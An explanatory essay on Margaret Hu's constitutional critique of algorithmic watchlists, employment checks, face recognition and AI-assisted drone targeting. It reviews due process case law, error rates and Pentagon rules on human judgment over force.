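# Margaret Hu on the constitutional limits of AI in national security decisions

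## What does Margaret Hu argue, and where does the argument come from?

Margaret Hu is a professor of constitutional law at William & Mary Law School. She studies what happens to constitutional rights when US government agencies use databases, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) to judge who might be dangerous. Those judgments can affect who boards a plane, who keeps a job and, abroad, whom a drone strikes. Hu thinks the Constitution's protections are built around an official who investigates one person at a time, and that they work badly when software screens everybody.

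She has made this case in pieces, across law review articles, a book chapter, testimony to Congress and a casebook. Assembled, the pieces form an argument in four steps:

1. Agencies gather more data than their staff can read.
2. They therefore leave the reading to algorithms, which turn the data into judgments about who is a threat.
3. The people on the receiving end can rarely see how a judgment came about, and may not know that one exists, so they can hardly contest it.
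4. The government thus uses its power over them without the checks that the Constitution requires.

Most people who have worked in intelligence would agree that there is too much to read. Russell Travers, a former deputy director of the National Counterterrorism Center, the US agency that pools intelligence about terrorism, spoke alongside Hu in October 2025. According to *GRI hosts talk on AI use for national security, discusses risks*, a report in the student newspaper The Flat Hat, he put the load at about 10,000 cables a day, containing about 16,000 names. Spending one minute on each name would take 33 people working eight-hour days and doing nothing else, and spending ten minutes would take more than 300. Travers concluded that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are now necessary for this work.

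In *Metadeath*, a 2017 book chapter about drone strikes, Hu relied on documents that Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, had leaked to describe the move to algorithms. She wrote that human analysts used to turn data into intelligence, and that agencies now appear to use algorithms and supercomputers because they lack the people to do it. *Big Data Blacklisting* (Hu, 2016) examines how difficult it is to contest the results. Hu uses the term "big data blacklisting" for treating people as guilty until proven innocent because a government database or algorithm flagged them. She admits there that writing about classified programs involves some speculation, and she does not reject all big data tools.

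Most of the dispute is over the constitutional conclusion. A government lawyer could accept all the earlier steps of the argument and still reply that an hour's delay at an airport does not deprive anyone of liberty, or that a watchlist is useless once the people on it can read it.

### A decade at the Justice Department

Hu joined the Civil Rights Division of the US Department of Justice on 10 September 2001. The terrorist attacks came the next morning, and she volunteered when the department asked for people to join a task force. The Flat Hat quotes her as saying that over the next ten years she watched the rise of systems that collect, combine, store and analyze data for counterterrorism and border security. In Hester's interview for a business magazine, *Constitutional Law, Fundamental Rights, and Policymaking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Hu says that part of her job was to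 give policy guidance on databases and analytics programs for immigration enforcement and homeland security.

This background probably explains why Hu gives so much attention to routine administrative systems. She writes at length about the website employers use to check whether a new hire may legally work. She sees that website and a terrorist watchlist as part of the same problem, because with each, a database result can stop a person from doing something they were otherwise free to do.

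In 2015 Hu's usual term was "big data", but in 2025 she described what she saw at the Justice Department as the rise of "AI systems". The change matters a little for her argument. When a program that compares a name and birth date with a government record makes a mistake, a clerk can usually find out why. With a large machine learning model, even the engineers may be unable to explain a particular result. Judgments have therefore become harder to contest since Hu first wrote about the problem, and some of her older examples are easier to fix than the newer ones.

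William & Mary Law School lists Margaret Hu's articles back to 2012. Her argument builds on three from 2015: *Big Data Blacklisting* (the issue came out in March 2016), *Small Data Surveillance v. Big Data Cybersurveillance* and *Taxonomy of the Snowden Disclosures*. In 2017 she published *Algorithmic Jim Crow*, *Metadeath* and *Horizontal Cybersurveillance Through Sentiment Analysis*. The last is an essay on software that gauges the mood of whole populations to predict terrorism or unrest. Hu expects such software to discourage people from speaking and associating freely. She testified before the Senate in November 2023 and published a short version of her testimony in the newspaper The Hill three days later.

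The casebook, Aspen Publishing's *AI Law and Policy* (2025), followed in July 2025. It has 1,110 pages and 28 chapters, including one on due process and equal protection and another on national security. Law schools now teach from it, according to William & Mary's *Margaret Hu releases leading casebook on AI and law* (2025). The book consists mainly of primary materials such as court cases, statutes and hearing transcripts, so the articles are a better source for Hu's own thesis.

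Hu's *From the national surveillance state to the cybersurveillance state* starts from a theory by Jack Balkin of Yale and Sanford Levinson of the University of Texas. They described what they called the National Surveillance State, in which a government invests heavily in technology and bureaucracy to gather information for domestic security. They warned that it could create a parallel system of law enforcement that bypasses the criminal courts and their rules. Hu adds a close look at individual surveillance programs and a claim about which part of the Constitution should constrain them.

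### The legal terms

Five legal ideas recur in Hu's work. One hypothetical case illustrates all of them. An agency's software gives a traveler a high threat score, and the agency bars her from flying.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Courts read two protections into these words. The first, procedural due process, requires the government to use fair procedures, such as notice and a hearing, before it takes away any of these. If flying counts as part of the traveler's liberty, the agency owes her an explanation and a chance to answer it.

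Substantive due process is the doctrine that the government may not take away some liberties without strong justification, however fair the procedure. A lifetime ban on travel for everyone with a high score might fail this test even if each person had a full hearing about the score. The doctrine is notoriously vague, and Hu quotes the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky's observation that Supreme Court opinions never define it. In practice, courts tend to protect a right strongly if they call it "fundamental" or find it deeply rooted in the nation's history. Restrictions on any other liberty need only a rational connection to a legitimate government aim.

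The separation of powers divides government among Congress, the president and the courts, so that each can check the others. Congress passes the law that sets up the no-fly program, an agency under the president runs it, and a judge can order the agency to take the traveler's name off the list.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to others without a principle to guide them. If a statute told the agency only to bar from flying "anyone the software rates as risky", critics could object that a programmer had written the law.

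The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security. If the traveler sues and the government persuades the judge that her file would expose an informant, the case may end without anyone deciding whether the score was right. The law site Jotwell's review of Hu's blacklisting article identifies trade secrecy as another obstacle. A company that sold the agency its software may have its own reasons to keep the workings private.

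### Small data and big data

Most of Hu's work relies on a contrast between small data and big data surveillance. In small data surveillance, an investigator begins with a suspect, perhaps because of a tip, and then gathers facts about that person, such as where he goes, whom he calls, and what he buys. In big data surveillance, an agency begins with data about everyone and finds suspects by using software to search for patterns that somebody has marked as suspicious.

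Hu describes the big data version as targeting suspicious data instead of suspicious people. The software flags a Social Security number that doesn't match a record, or a phone's metadata (who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said), and the person linked to that data faces the consequences. In her *Small Data* article, Hu calls the assembled record a "digital avatar," a virtual version of a person that merges biographical records with bodily data such as fingerprints and may come to stand in for the actual person.

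Hu also argues from cost, and this may be the best part of her argument. In a small data world, she points out, both the law and the government's shortage of money and staff protected people. A government that wanted to take freedoms away from many people at once generally had to do it physically, by mass imprisonment or internment, which everybody could see. Removing names from a voter roll by database costs almost nothing by comparison and can happen out of sight. The Constitution's safeguards were built on the assumption that those practical limits would hold, since nobody needed a rule against investigating the whole population while it was impossible.

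Hu looks to due process for such a rule, rather than to the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures. She argues that the Fourth Amendment does not generally cover the routine, bureaucratic screening that interests her.

The distinction between "small data" and "big data" is not sharp, and Hu acknowledges that neither term has a settled definition. She says that the employment check, for example, might once have looked too modest to count as big data, yet a 2014 White House report treated it as a big data program. Mass suspicion also predates computers. The anti-communist blacklists of the 1950s, from which she takes her term, hurt thousands of innocent people using paper files. What is new is the scale, which she puts in the millions, and how little effort it takes. These are differences of degree, so a court that accepted her reasoning would still have to decide how much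 data is too much.

### The 2023 testimony

In *The Philosophy of AI*, Hu (2023) gave the Senate's homeland security committee the most general version of her view on 8 November 2023: "Either the Law governs AI, or AI governs the Law." She asked the senators to think of AI as a philosophy more than a technology. The practical point is that any system that sorts people contains answers to questions such as what counts as evidence and which mistakes are tolerable. Once a government acts on the sorting, those answers begin to work like rules of law, although no legislature voted for them.

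Hu thinks the Constitution and AI compete. The Constitution divides power and lets a person who has been denied a right challenge the denial directly. AI, on her account, tends to centralize power and shift it toward private companies, and it offers a "shortcut to governance" that can move power without democratic consent.

AI is often called a "black box" because the people it affects cannot see or understand its reasoning. Hu then divided this box into three opaque boxes: design, translation and application. She gave no worked example from national security. Suppose, though, that a border agency's software scores every arriving traveler from 0 to 100, officers take anyone above 80 aside for questioning, and a woman scores 83.

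Design is the opacity of the tool itself. The woman cannot find out which records went into her 83, and the agency may be unable to explain why she did not get a 79. The definition Hu borrows from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale covers both problems, because it includes data or algorithms that a person cannot access and algorithms too complex to restate as rules she could follow. A court order could cure the secrecy but not the complexity.

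Translation covers the human choices around the tool. Somebody decided what counted as a "threat" when the developers trained the software, and somebody picked 80 as the cutoff. If the developers used records of past stops, the software learned whom officers used to stop, which may differ from who was dangerous. Hu warns that the people who build and sell a system may not notice the commitments they have put into it.

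Application is what the system does once it is in use. Other agencies might receive the 83 and later use it in a visa decision. Officers might stop paying attention to anyone below 80. Travelers who suspect that foreign phone calls raise the score might call their relatives less. Inspecting the code would reveal none of this. Hu's division is most useful for showing that a law that only forced agencies to reveal their algorithms would leave two of the boxes hidden.

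She applied the same three boxes to constitutional law, where the text is brief, judges interpret it by rival methods, and its effects on society are hard to trace. She also granted that people have written their biases into the law. The comparison is candid but awkward, because if law is opaque too, opacity alone cannot be the problem with AI. The difference must lie in what a person can do about it. A judge normally gives reasons, and the losing side can usually appeal, but the woman with the 83 was given no reasons that she could challenge. Hu comes close to this point when she says that AI systems may be almost impossible to challenge, and her case would be stronger if she relied on it more than on philosophy.

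The frame explains why she groups employment checks, voter rolls, watchlists and drone strikes together, when most lawyers would treat them as four separate subjects. It also explains why better accuracy would not satisfy her, since a traveler still could not find out about or answer a secret score, even a perfectly accurate one.

Hu's testimony is much less help in deciding a case. Suppose Congress passed a statute that authorized the border score, fixed the cutoff at 80 and gave everyone above it a review by a human officer. The law would formally govern the AI, but the score would still determine who waits in the side room. It is hard to tell which side of Hu's either/or this falls on. A judge hearing the woman's lawsuit would want to know what the agency took from her, which clause protects it and what procedure would have been enough, and the testimony has no test for any of these. Hu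 later told Hester that policymakers should ask whether a development is consistent with the rule of law and with the ideals of the country's founding and reconstruction, but that advice has no such test either.

Her articles come closer to arguments a court could use. In one, she proposes checking the science behind mass surveillance much as judges check expert evidence before a trial. In another, she asks whether freedom from big data blacklisting should count as a fundamental liberty, and concedes that case law does not yet appear to recognize such a claim.

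## How can algorithmic vetting and watchlists deny due process?

In *Big Data Blacklisting*, Hu examines government programs that control who may work, vote, fly or stay in the country. The programs have different purposes but follow the same steps. An agency collects records about a large population, and software compares them. The system flags a person if something looks suspicious, and an official or an employer then denies her something, such as a job or a seat on a plane. The burden of proof falls on her, because she has to discover the flag and show that it is wrong without the government ever having to show that it is correct.

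A database match can harm a person as much as a mismatch can. Florida and Colorado looked for noncitizens on their voter rolls by checking names from driver's license records against a federal immigration database. A voter who had become a citizen after getting a license could appear to be a noncitizen if the database was out of date.

### One man on the No Fly List

Yonas Fikre, a US citizen from Portland, Oregon, traveled to Sudan on business in 2009. According to his lawsuit, FBI agents there told him that he was on the No Fly List and offered to help get him off it if he informed on members of his mosque. He refused. He then went to the United Arab Emirates, where the authorities held him for 106 days, and later to Sweden, because he could not fly home. He returned to Portland in February 2015 on a private jet arranged by the Swedish government. In 2016 the US government took him off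 the list without explaining why he had been on it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* (2016) describes how the government adds a person to its terrorist watchlist. An agency nominates someone, and the Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI manages, checks that the facts support a "reasonable suspicion" of involvement in terrorism. For the No Fly List, the person must also meet stricter criteria, such as posing a threat to an aircraft. A hunch or a person's religion is not supposed to be enough. In 2014, however, a federal judge disclosed that the reasonable suspicion standard had a secret exception. And after a man tried to blow up a Detroit-bound plane on Christmas Day 2009, officials moved a group of people onto the No Fly List, including some with no known personal involvement in terrorism. Officials took more than two years to review those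 names.

People made all of these decisions. From what is publicly known, the software mainly compares passengers' details with names that officials have already chosen, so the No Fly List is a better example of secrecy than of automated judgment.

A traveler whom an airline turns away can file a complaint with DHS TRIP, the Department of Homeland Security's redress program, which passes it to the Terrorist Screening Center. The Center decides whether her name stays on the list. Until 2015, the traveler received a letter that would neither confirm nor deny that she was on any list. Under the revised rules, she may learn that she is on the No Fly List and get a summary of the reasons, although Hu points out that the summary can be incomplete or missing. She can ask a federal appeals court to review the outcome, but she has no guaranteed access to the underlying evidence and no live hearing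 where she can question witnesses.

### The No Work List

Critics call E-Verify, the website for checking new hires, the "No Work List". An employer enters the worker's name, birth date and Social Security number, and software compares them with Social Security and immigration records. If the details don't match, the software returns a "tentative nonconfirmation", and the worker has eight working days to contact the government. If she doesn't resolve the mismatch, the employer may fire her. When Hu wrote, the worker had no formal way to appeal the system's final result.

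Jessica St. Pierre, a US citizen in Florida, lost a job at a telecommunications company this way. She was out of work for three months and then took a job at much lower pay. With help from an immigration law group, she learned that the apparent cause was two spaces her employer had typed after her last name.

E-Verify fits Hu's theory better than the No Fly List does. Nobody suspected St. Pierre of anything until the data did not match. Her story suggests that ordinary notice would fix much of the problem, since the mistake was easy to understand once somebody looked. But the notice has to come from the employer. In a 2009 evaluation that Hu cites, 98 percent of employers reported always telling workers about a mismatch, but only 58 percent of affected workers remembered being told, and 28 percent of their files contained a signed copy of the notice.

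### How often are the flags wrong?

Hu's evidence on E-Verify is detailed, but most of it dates from 2006 to 2010. In 2006 the Social Security Administration estimated that 17.8 million of its records, or 4.1 percent, had discrepancies in a name, birth date or citizenship status. Of those records, 12.7 million belonged to US citizens. The share of E-Verify checks that produced a mismatch later fell from 8 percent to about 2.6 percent.

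A government audit covering fiscal year 2009 found 189,000 new hires whose status remained unresolved. Hu cites this audit when she writes that employers may have denied work to as many as 189,000 citizens and other authorized workers. Her figure needs correcting because some of those new hires presumably had no right to work and saw no point in contesting the result.

Her numbers for the No Fly List have a similar problem. She reports 700,000 names in 2007 and 550,000 in 2012, but a news story cited in her footnotes puts the 2012 list at 21,000. The larger numbers probably describe the government's whole terrorist watchlist. According to the Congressional Research Service, the head of the Terrorist Screening Center testified in 2014 that the watchlist held about 800,000 identities, with about 8 percent of them (roughly 64,000) on the No Fly List.

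Hu cites a finding that 35 percent of the names were outdated. *Elhady Reversed* (Mara, 2024), a law review essay, cites a 2007 Justice Department audit that found errors in 43 percent of the No Fly List records it reviewed. Neither figure measures how often people are wrongly listed, because a record can have the wrong birth date and still describe a dangerous person. Outsiders cannot calculate that rate without knowing who on the list is a threat.

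US Citizenship and Immigration Services publishes annual results for E-Verify. In recent years the system has automatically cleared more than 98 percent of workers, slightly better than in Hu's older data. That figure doesn't show how many of the rest were lawful workers who gave up or never heard about the mismatch.

### Weighing a secret flag

Courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. A judge weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure (including how much additional safeguards would reduce it), and the government's interest. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against a man who had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing, because it thought a written process was enough when he could have a full hearing later.

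Suppose that software secretly screens a million airline passengers, ten of whom are dangerous. It catches all ten but also flags one in a thousand of the others, so about 1,000 of the 1,010 people it flags are harmless. The government can truthfully claim an error rate of 0.1 percent, and a flagged passenger can reply, also truthfully, that 99 percent of flags are wrong. Under *Mathews*, judges must consider the general run of cases, but the decision does not settle whether that means everybody screened or everybody flagged. The flagged group seems like the right one, since nobody else loses anything.

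The private interest is serious if the flag bans a passenger from flying, but small if it only leads to a twenty-minute search. Extra procedure could be valuable in either case, because the passenger may be the only person who knows that the suspicious payment was her rent. The government will answer that explaining the flag could expose an informant or warn a real terrorist that agents are watching him.

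An algorithm makes this harder, because the agency may have no reason to give her except the score. She would need to see the data about her, or have a person decide the case again without the score. Hu suggests a similar approach for the No Fly List, with a nomination and appeals process based on human intelligence, in which the listed person can challenge the evidence and witnesses.

Mara argues that in practice the government's interest usually prevails, because judges defer so heavily to national security claims that they discount the harm to the traveler and the risk of error. She thinks courts should consider a different test for watchlists.

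### When a damaging label is not enough

A court applies the *Mathews* test only after a person shows that the government took away life, liberty or property. Being called a terrorist does not automatically count as such a loss. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police gave shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man who had no shoplifting conviction. The Supreme Court held that the damage to his reputation did not, by itself, deprive him of liberty. He needed to show some further loss, such as a change in his legal rights, a rule lawyers call "stigma-plus". Five years earlier, in *Wisconsin v. Constantineau*, a woman had won a similar case because the police notice about her also barred shops from selling her alcohol.

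The rule works badly for secret lists. If the government keeps a label secret, it can argue that nobody's reputation has suffered in public. If the label leads only to delays and searches, the government can argue that there is no "plus". Secrecy therefore stops a person from correcting the label and also helps to defeat her lawsuit over it. In his Jotwell review of Hu's article, Frank Pasquale calls the Court's approach "quaint, even antique", because one mistaken classification can now lead to many others.

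### What the courts have decided

The clearest victory for Hu's side came in a No Fly List case, *Latif v. Holder* (2014). Thirteen people whom airlines had refused to carry sued, and a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the old redress process violated procedural due process. The government then revised the redress rules and told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list, four years after the case began. Some of the remaining plaintiffs challenged the revised rules, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the rules in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), even though the government had withheld some of its reasons and refused a live hearing.

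People on the wider watchlist have had less success in court. They can usually fly, but they may face long searches and questioning every time. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2019), a trial judge in Virginia held that this group, too, had a right to better procedures. He called their redress process "a black box" because people who used it were not even told whether they were listed. The Fourth Circuit reversed him in 2021, holding that delays at airports and borders had not deprived the plaintiffs of liberty and that their reputational claim failed under the stigma-plus test. Mara notes that the Sixth Circuit had already described such burdens as "incidental" and "negligible".

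Border officers repeatedly stopped and questioned Mohamed Khairullah from 2019 onward, while he was mayor of Prospect Park, New Jersey. During one stop, officials told him his name was off the watchlist. In May 2023 the White House withdrew his invitation to an Eid celebration and told him only that the Secret Service had not cleared him. He believes the watchlist was the reason, and he sued that September. If he is right, a listing can keep affecting someone after the government deletes it.

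In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government argued that Fikre's case was over because it had removed him from the list and would not put him back "based on the currently available information". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because that promise did not rule out listing him again for doing the same things in future. The Court did not decide whether the government had treated him fairly. Without this ruling, though, the government could escape judgment by delisting anyone who sued.

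The cases support a narrower claim than Hu's. Courts will require some fair procedure when a list stops a person from flying, but most do not treat the listing itself as a loss of liberty.

### Why Hu turns to substantive due process

Hu thinks better procedures would address only part of the problem. In a procedural due process case, a court assumes that the government may use a database to screen people for jobs and reviews only whether it did so fairly. Substantive due process lets the court consider whether the government should use the database at all. If courts treated freedom from big data blacklisting as a fundamental liberty, as she suggests, being flagged would itself be the injury, so Khairullah would not need to prove that he had missed a flight. The government could still keep some lists, but it would have to show that they were necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling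 purpose.

Pasquale supports her in the Jotwell review. He argues that procedural rights are of little use when nobody can see how a system reached its result. He adds that the people it wrongly flags can't rely on politics either, because they may never find out what they have in common. His point about politics is a good argument against leaving the whole matter to Congress.

The precedents are much less encouraging. Hu relies on two Supreme Court cases from 1977: *Whalen v. Roe*, about New York's database of people prescribed certain drugs, and a case about President Nixon's papers. Both opinions mention a possible right to informational privacy, but the government won both cases. It won again in *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), where the Court assumed that such a right existed without deciding the question. Hu called her own approach "complicated and perhaps wishful".

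Hu's argument became even less likely to succeed in 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The Court held that a right missing from the Constitution's text must be deeply rooted in the nation's history and tradition, and a right to be free of digital blacklists has no long history. Hu had drawn on *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 same-sex marriage decision, which gave more weight to dignity and autonomy.

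Hu's best reply might be to describe the right in older terms. The legal scholar Aaron Caplan, whom she cites, starts from the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. He argues that due process should protect people from similar treatment by government blacklists. This version of the right has a long history, but a court would still have to accept that keeping someone off a plane is a punishment rather than a precaution.

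### Equal screening and unequal results

Jim Crow laws separated people by race and claimed to treat them equally. Hu's 2017 article *Algorithmic Jim Crow* warns that algorithmic immigration vetting could be "equal but separate," with everyone going through the same check but the results sorting people by race, religion or national origin. In the 2009 evaluation of E-Verify, for example, the system wrongly flagged about 0.1 percent of native-born citizens and 3.2 percent of foreign-born citizens, counting only the mistakes that workers contested and cleared up.

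This argument faces a serious obstacle in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold President Trump's restrictions on entry from several mostly Muslim countries. It accepted the security rationale under a lenient standard, despite his statements about Muslims. Software with no explicit reference to religion would probably be easier to defend, especially since equal protection claims normally require proof that officials meant to discriminate. But the case concerned foreigners seeking to enter the country, so it is a weaker precedent against a citizen who loses her job.

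*Facial Recognition AI* (Hu, 2025) extends the argument from records to faces. A worker cannot easily hide or change her face the way she can correct a misspelled name. The article cites a 2019 federal study in which face recognition software was 10 to 100 times more likely to produce false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. It also describes a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system sent employees "match alerts" from 2012 to 2020 about suspected criminals. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that employees then followed customers, refused to sell to them and called the police. The alerts closely resemble the shoplifter flyer in *Paul v. Davis*, but the Constitution does not bind a pharmacy, so the government brought the case under consumer protection law.

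Hu's main example is the search for the man who killed the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York in December 2024. A customer at a McDonald's in Pennsylvania, not face recognition, identified the suspect, Luigi Mangione. Hu concludes that giving up privacy does not necessarily make the police more effective. One search for a masked man is weak evidence for that, and the picture that led to the arrest came from a surveillance camera.

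The 2025 article again proposes substantive due process but does not address *Dobbs* when discussing the doctrine. It relies partly on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a Fourth Amendment case that required police to get a warrant for a suspect's phone location records. However, Hu noted in her blacklisting article that courts generally will not use substantive due process where a more specific amendment applies. That rule could make the doctrine unavailable for many police searches.

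Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Virginia and Washington forbid police to arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition match, according to Hu. Under these laws, a software error alone is not enough to jail someone, and the states could adopt them without a court first recognizing a new constitutional right.

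## Does a person still decide when data selects the target?

The harm from watchlists and employment checks is mostly lost time, travel or work. Hu's chapter *Metadeath* examines what happens when the US government uses similar methods to help choose whom it kills. It starts from a remark by Michael Hayden, who had run the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA: "We kill people based on metadata."

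In the chapter's abstract, Hu argues that surveillance tools used to serve human decisions, and that Snowden's documents suggest humans now serve the surveillance. In one document, an NSA columnist proposes a mission statement for the agency: "building informed decision makers" through "deity-like monitoring" of targets. Hu singles out the word "building", and her point seems to be that investigators used wiretaps to answer questions they already had, while the newer systems shape what officials think there is to decide.

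The column sounds at least half joking, so it is weak evidence of how the agency works. Hu infers from Hayden's line only that metadata helps to "inform" drone strikes, which could mean using a phone to locate a commander whom the CIA has followed for years. Her argument depends on a much bigger step, which is using phone records to decide that a stranger is a militant.

### From phone records to a strike

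In a hypothetical case, an agency collects a region's phone records, and its software looks for habits that a few known couriers share, such as switching phones often, traveling between certain towns and calling numbers linked to militants. The software then scores every other phone by how closely it fits the pattern. An analyst combines the highest scores with any other available reports, and the agency nominates one phone's user as a target. If senior officials approve, a drone follows the phone.

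Hu reports that some experts call the product of such a process an "algorithmic hologram", an image that big data projects instead of a reflection of reality. For example, a file of several thousand calls looks like close knowledge of a man, but it may contain nothing about why he made them.

Ahmad Zaidan says this happened to him. He worked for Al Jazeera for more than twenty years, interviewed Osama bin Laden before the September 11 attacks, and phoned and visited militants for his job. According to Lawfare's *Judicial Review of Decisions to Kill American Citizens Under the AUMF*, 2015 press reports based on Snowden's documents suggested that a program analyzing links in metadata had picked him out and that he was on a US terrorist watchlist. Zaidan's lawsuit called the program SKYNET. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda and a courier who works for it could leave very similar phone records.

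The strongest reply to Hu is that many people still take part in the decision. Under guidance that President Obama issued in 2013, an agency nominated a target and the heads of the other relevant agencies reviewed it. If they all agreed and the target was a foreigner, the head of the nominating agency could approve the strike after notifying the president. The president made the decision if the target was a known US citizen. Zaidan's lawsuit did not identify anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States later attacked.

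Human intelligence also goes wrong. In 1998 US missiles destroyed the El-Shifa factory in Sudan. Officials said the factory was making chemical weapons for bin Laden, but its owners said it made medicine. Informants can lie for money or to settle a feud, and phone records may show that they lied. Hu herself writes that people inside the NSA openly debated whether the hologram was more reliable than traditional intelligence.

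This reply is convincing against the idea that software decides who dies, but weaker against Hu's claim that humans have come to serve the process. The officials consider only the candidates that reach them, and if a candidate's file comes from the same data as the nomination, they have little to check the nomination against.

### Sixteen thousand names a day

In his October 2025 talk with Hu, the former counterterrorism official Travers defended AI, arguing that an agency receiving about 16,000 names a day has no alternative. The Flat Hat quotes him calling large language models "imperative".

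Suppose again that each name takes ten minutes, which comes to about 2,667 hours of work a day. Suppose also that ten analysts, with 80 hours a day between them, read only the names that software selects. If it selects 1 percent of the names, they get 160 a day and can spend half an hour on each. At 10 percent, they get 1,600 and have three minutes for each.

An analyst with half an hour can notice that a suspicious caller is a journalist, but may miss it in three minutes. But the stricter filter also leaves 15,840 names unread, including any dangerous people the software scored too low. The analyst who gives final approval can only catch the software's mistake when it has flagged an innocent person. Whoever sets the cutoff therefore makes a large part of the decision before an analyst opens a file.

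The names that Travers described were leads to evaluate, and presumably very few were connected to a drone strike. An agency can review a short list of targets far more carefully than a day's cables. Travers was also uneasy about where the technology was heading. He said in the same talk that companies were compiling "unheard of amounts of information" and selling it to immigration authorities, that enforcement had swept up 170 Americans at the latest count, and that Americans were losing due process as a result.

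In her *Small Data* article, Hu proposes addressing unreliable data science with an inquiry modeled on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which requires judges to check that expert evidence is scientifically valid before a jury hears it. Applying it to targeting would mean asking how often a tool had been wrong in similar conditions. An official with three minutes can't work that out alone, so somebody would have to test the tool beforehand and put the error rate in the file.

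### The Pentagon's rule on human judgment

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person does not have to approve each shot. A commander can assess the area, decide to launch a weapon and leave it to select and attack targets by itself. Israel's Harpy drone, an early example, could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters in the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that US diplomats in 2016 described the standard as deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances.

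The scope of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* matters more to Hu's problem than its vagueness. The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that reads intelligence and recommends a building to bomb does not fire anything, so it appears to fall outside the directive. Under the directive, a pilot who then bombs the building has selected the target, even if he only accepted the first suggestion on a screen. He must still obey the law of war, but the directive has no rule on how much he should know about where the suggestion came from.

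Even the requirement of human judgment has been in some doubt. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon memo from January 2026 "apparently removed" it. The requirement probably survived, since the Congressional Research Service described it as still in force that April, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* did the same after the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft defense bill in June. A White House memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That deadline has passed, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version.

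The Senate committee's draft would write the judgment requirement into law and add that commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, trace the provision to Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. The provision would clarify whom to blame for a bad strike but would not by itself give that person more time or better information.

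### The war in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Within two weeks, the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was using AI to generate hundreds of recommended targets, locate them, rank them and even assess whether attacking them was legal. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, whose lead contractor is the data company Palantir. Maven searches satellite images, drone and sensor feeds, social media and data bought from brokers, and at the time it incorporated Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. (Anthropic was by then in a legal fight with the Pentagon over limits on how the military could use Claude.)

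Press reports early in the war said that the military had struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. People could still have checked each one. At an hour of one person's time per target, 1,000 targets take 125 eight-hour shifts, which a large military can easily staff, and planners may have studied many of the sites before the war. But to really decide, those people needed evidence of their own and had to feel free to say no. The Brennan Center cites media investigations which found that Israeli analysts in Gaza were under great pressure to approve AI-recommended targets quickly and did not corroborate them well enough.

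It also reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. Those figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and recognizing a tank is a different task from judging what a building is used for. Still, a *Daubert*-style review would give a commander figures like these.

One of the American strikes hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. AI's role in the strike is disputed.

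Hu does not appear to have commented on Minab, and how far the strike supports her argument depends on facts that are not public. If a database still listed the building under an earlier use, the mistake could have happened without any AI, as it did in 1999 when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had relied on faulty maps. The case would fit *Metadeath* much better if officers had the correct information, or a warning, and trusted the system's recommendation instead. Human approval of the strike would not settle the question, because a person checking the target against an outdated record would find that it matched.

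### What citizens have won in court

In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi asked a federal court in Washington to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, a US citizen in Yemen whom officials considered an al-Qaeda leader. Judge John Bates asked why the government needed a judge's approval to wiretap a citizen overseas but, by its own account, no judge could review a decision to kill one. He still dismissed the case, holding that the father lacked standing because he had not shown the kind of personal injury that lets someone sue. Bates also held that the decision to kill was a "political question", which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress.

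A drone killed Anwar al-Aulaqi in September 2011, and his father sued the responsible officials for damages. In 2014 Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled that courts could consider whether officials had killed a citizen without due process, but she dismissed the suit because she was unwilling to extend the precedents on damages claims against federal officials to cover it. Neither case offers much guidance on algorithms, because the government's stated reason for the strike was al-Aulaqi's personal role in planning attacks.

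The lawsuit that Zaidan brought in 2017 with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist in Syria, was closer to Hu's subject. Zaidan argued that SKYNET's analysis of his metadata had put him on a "Kill List". Collyer accepted, for the sake of argument, that he was on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists, but found that he lacked standing because nothing he alleged connected that list to decisions about whom to kill. He did not appeal, so the claim about an algorithm ended there.

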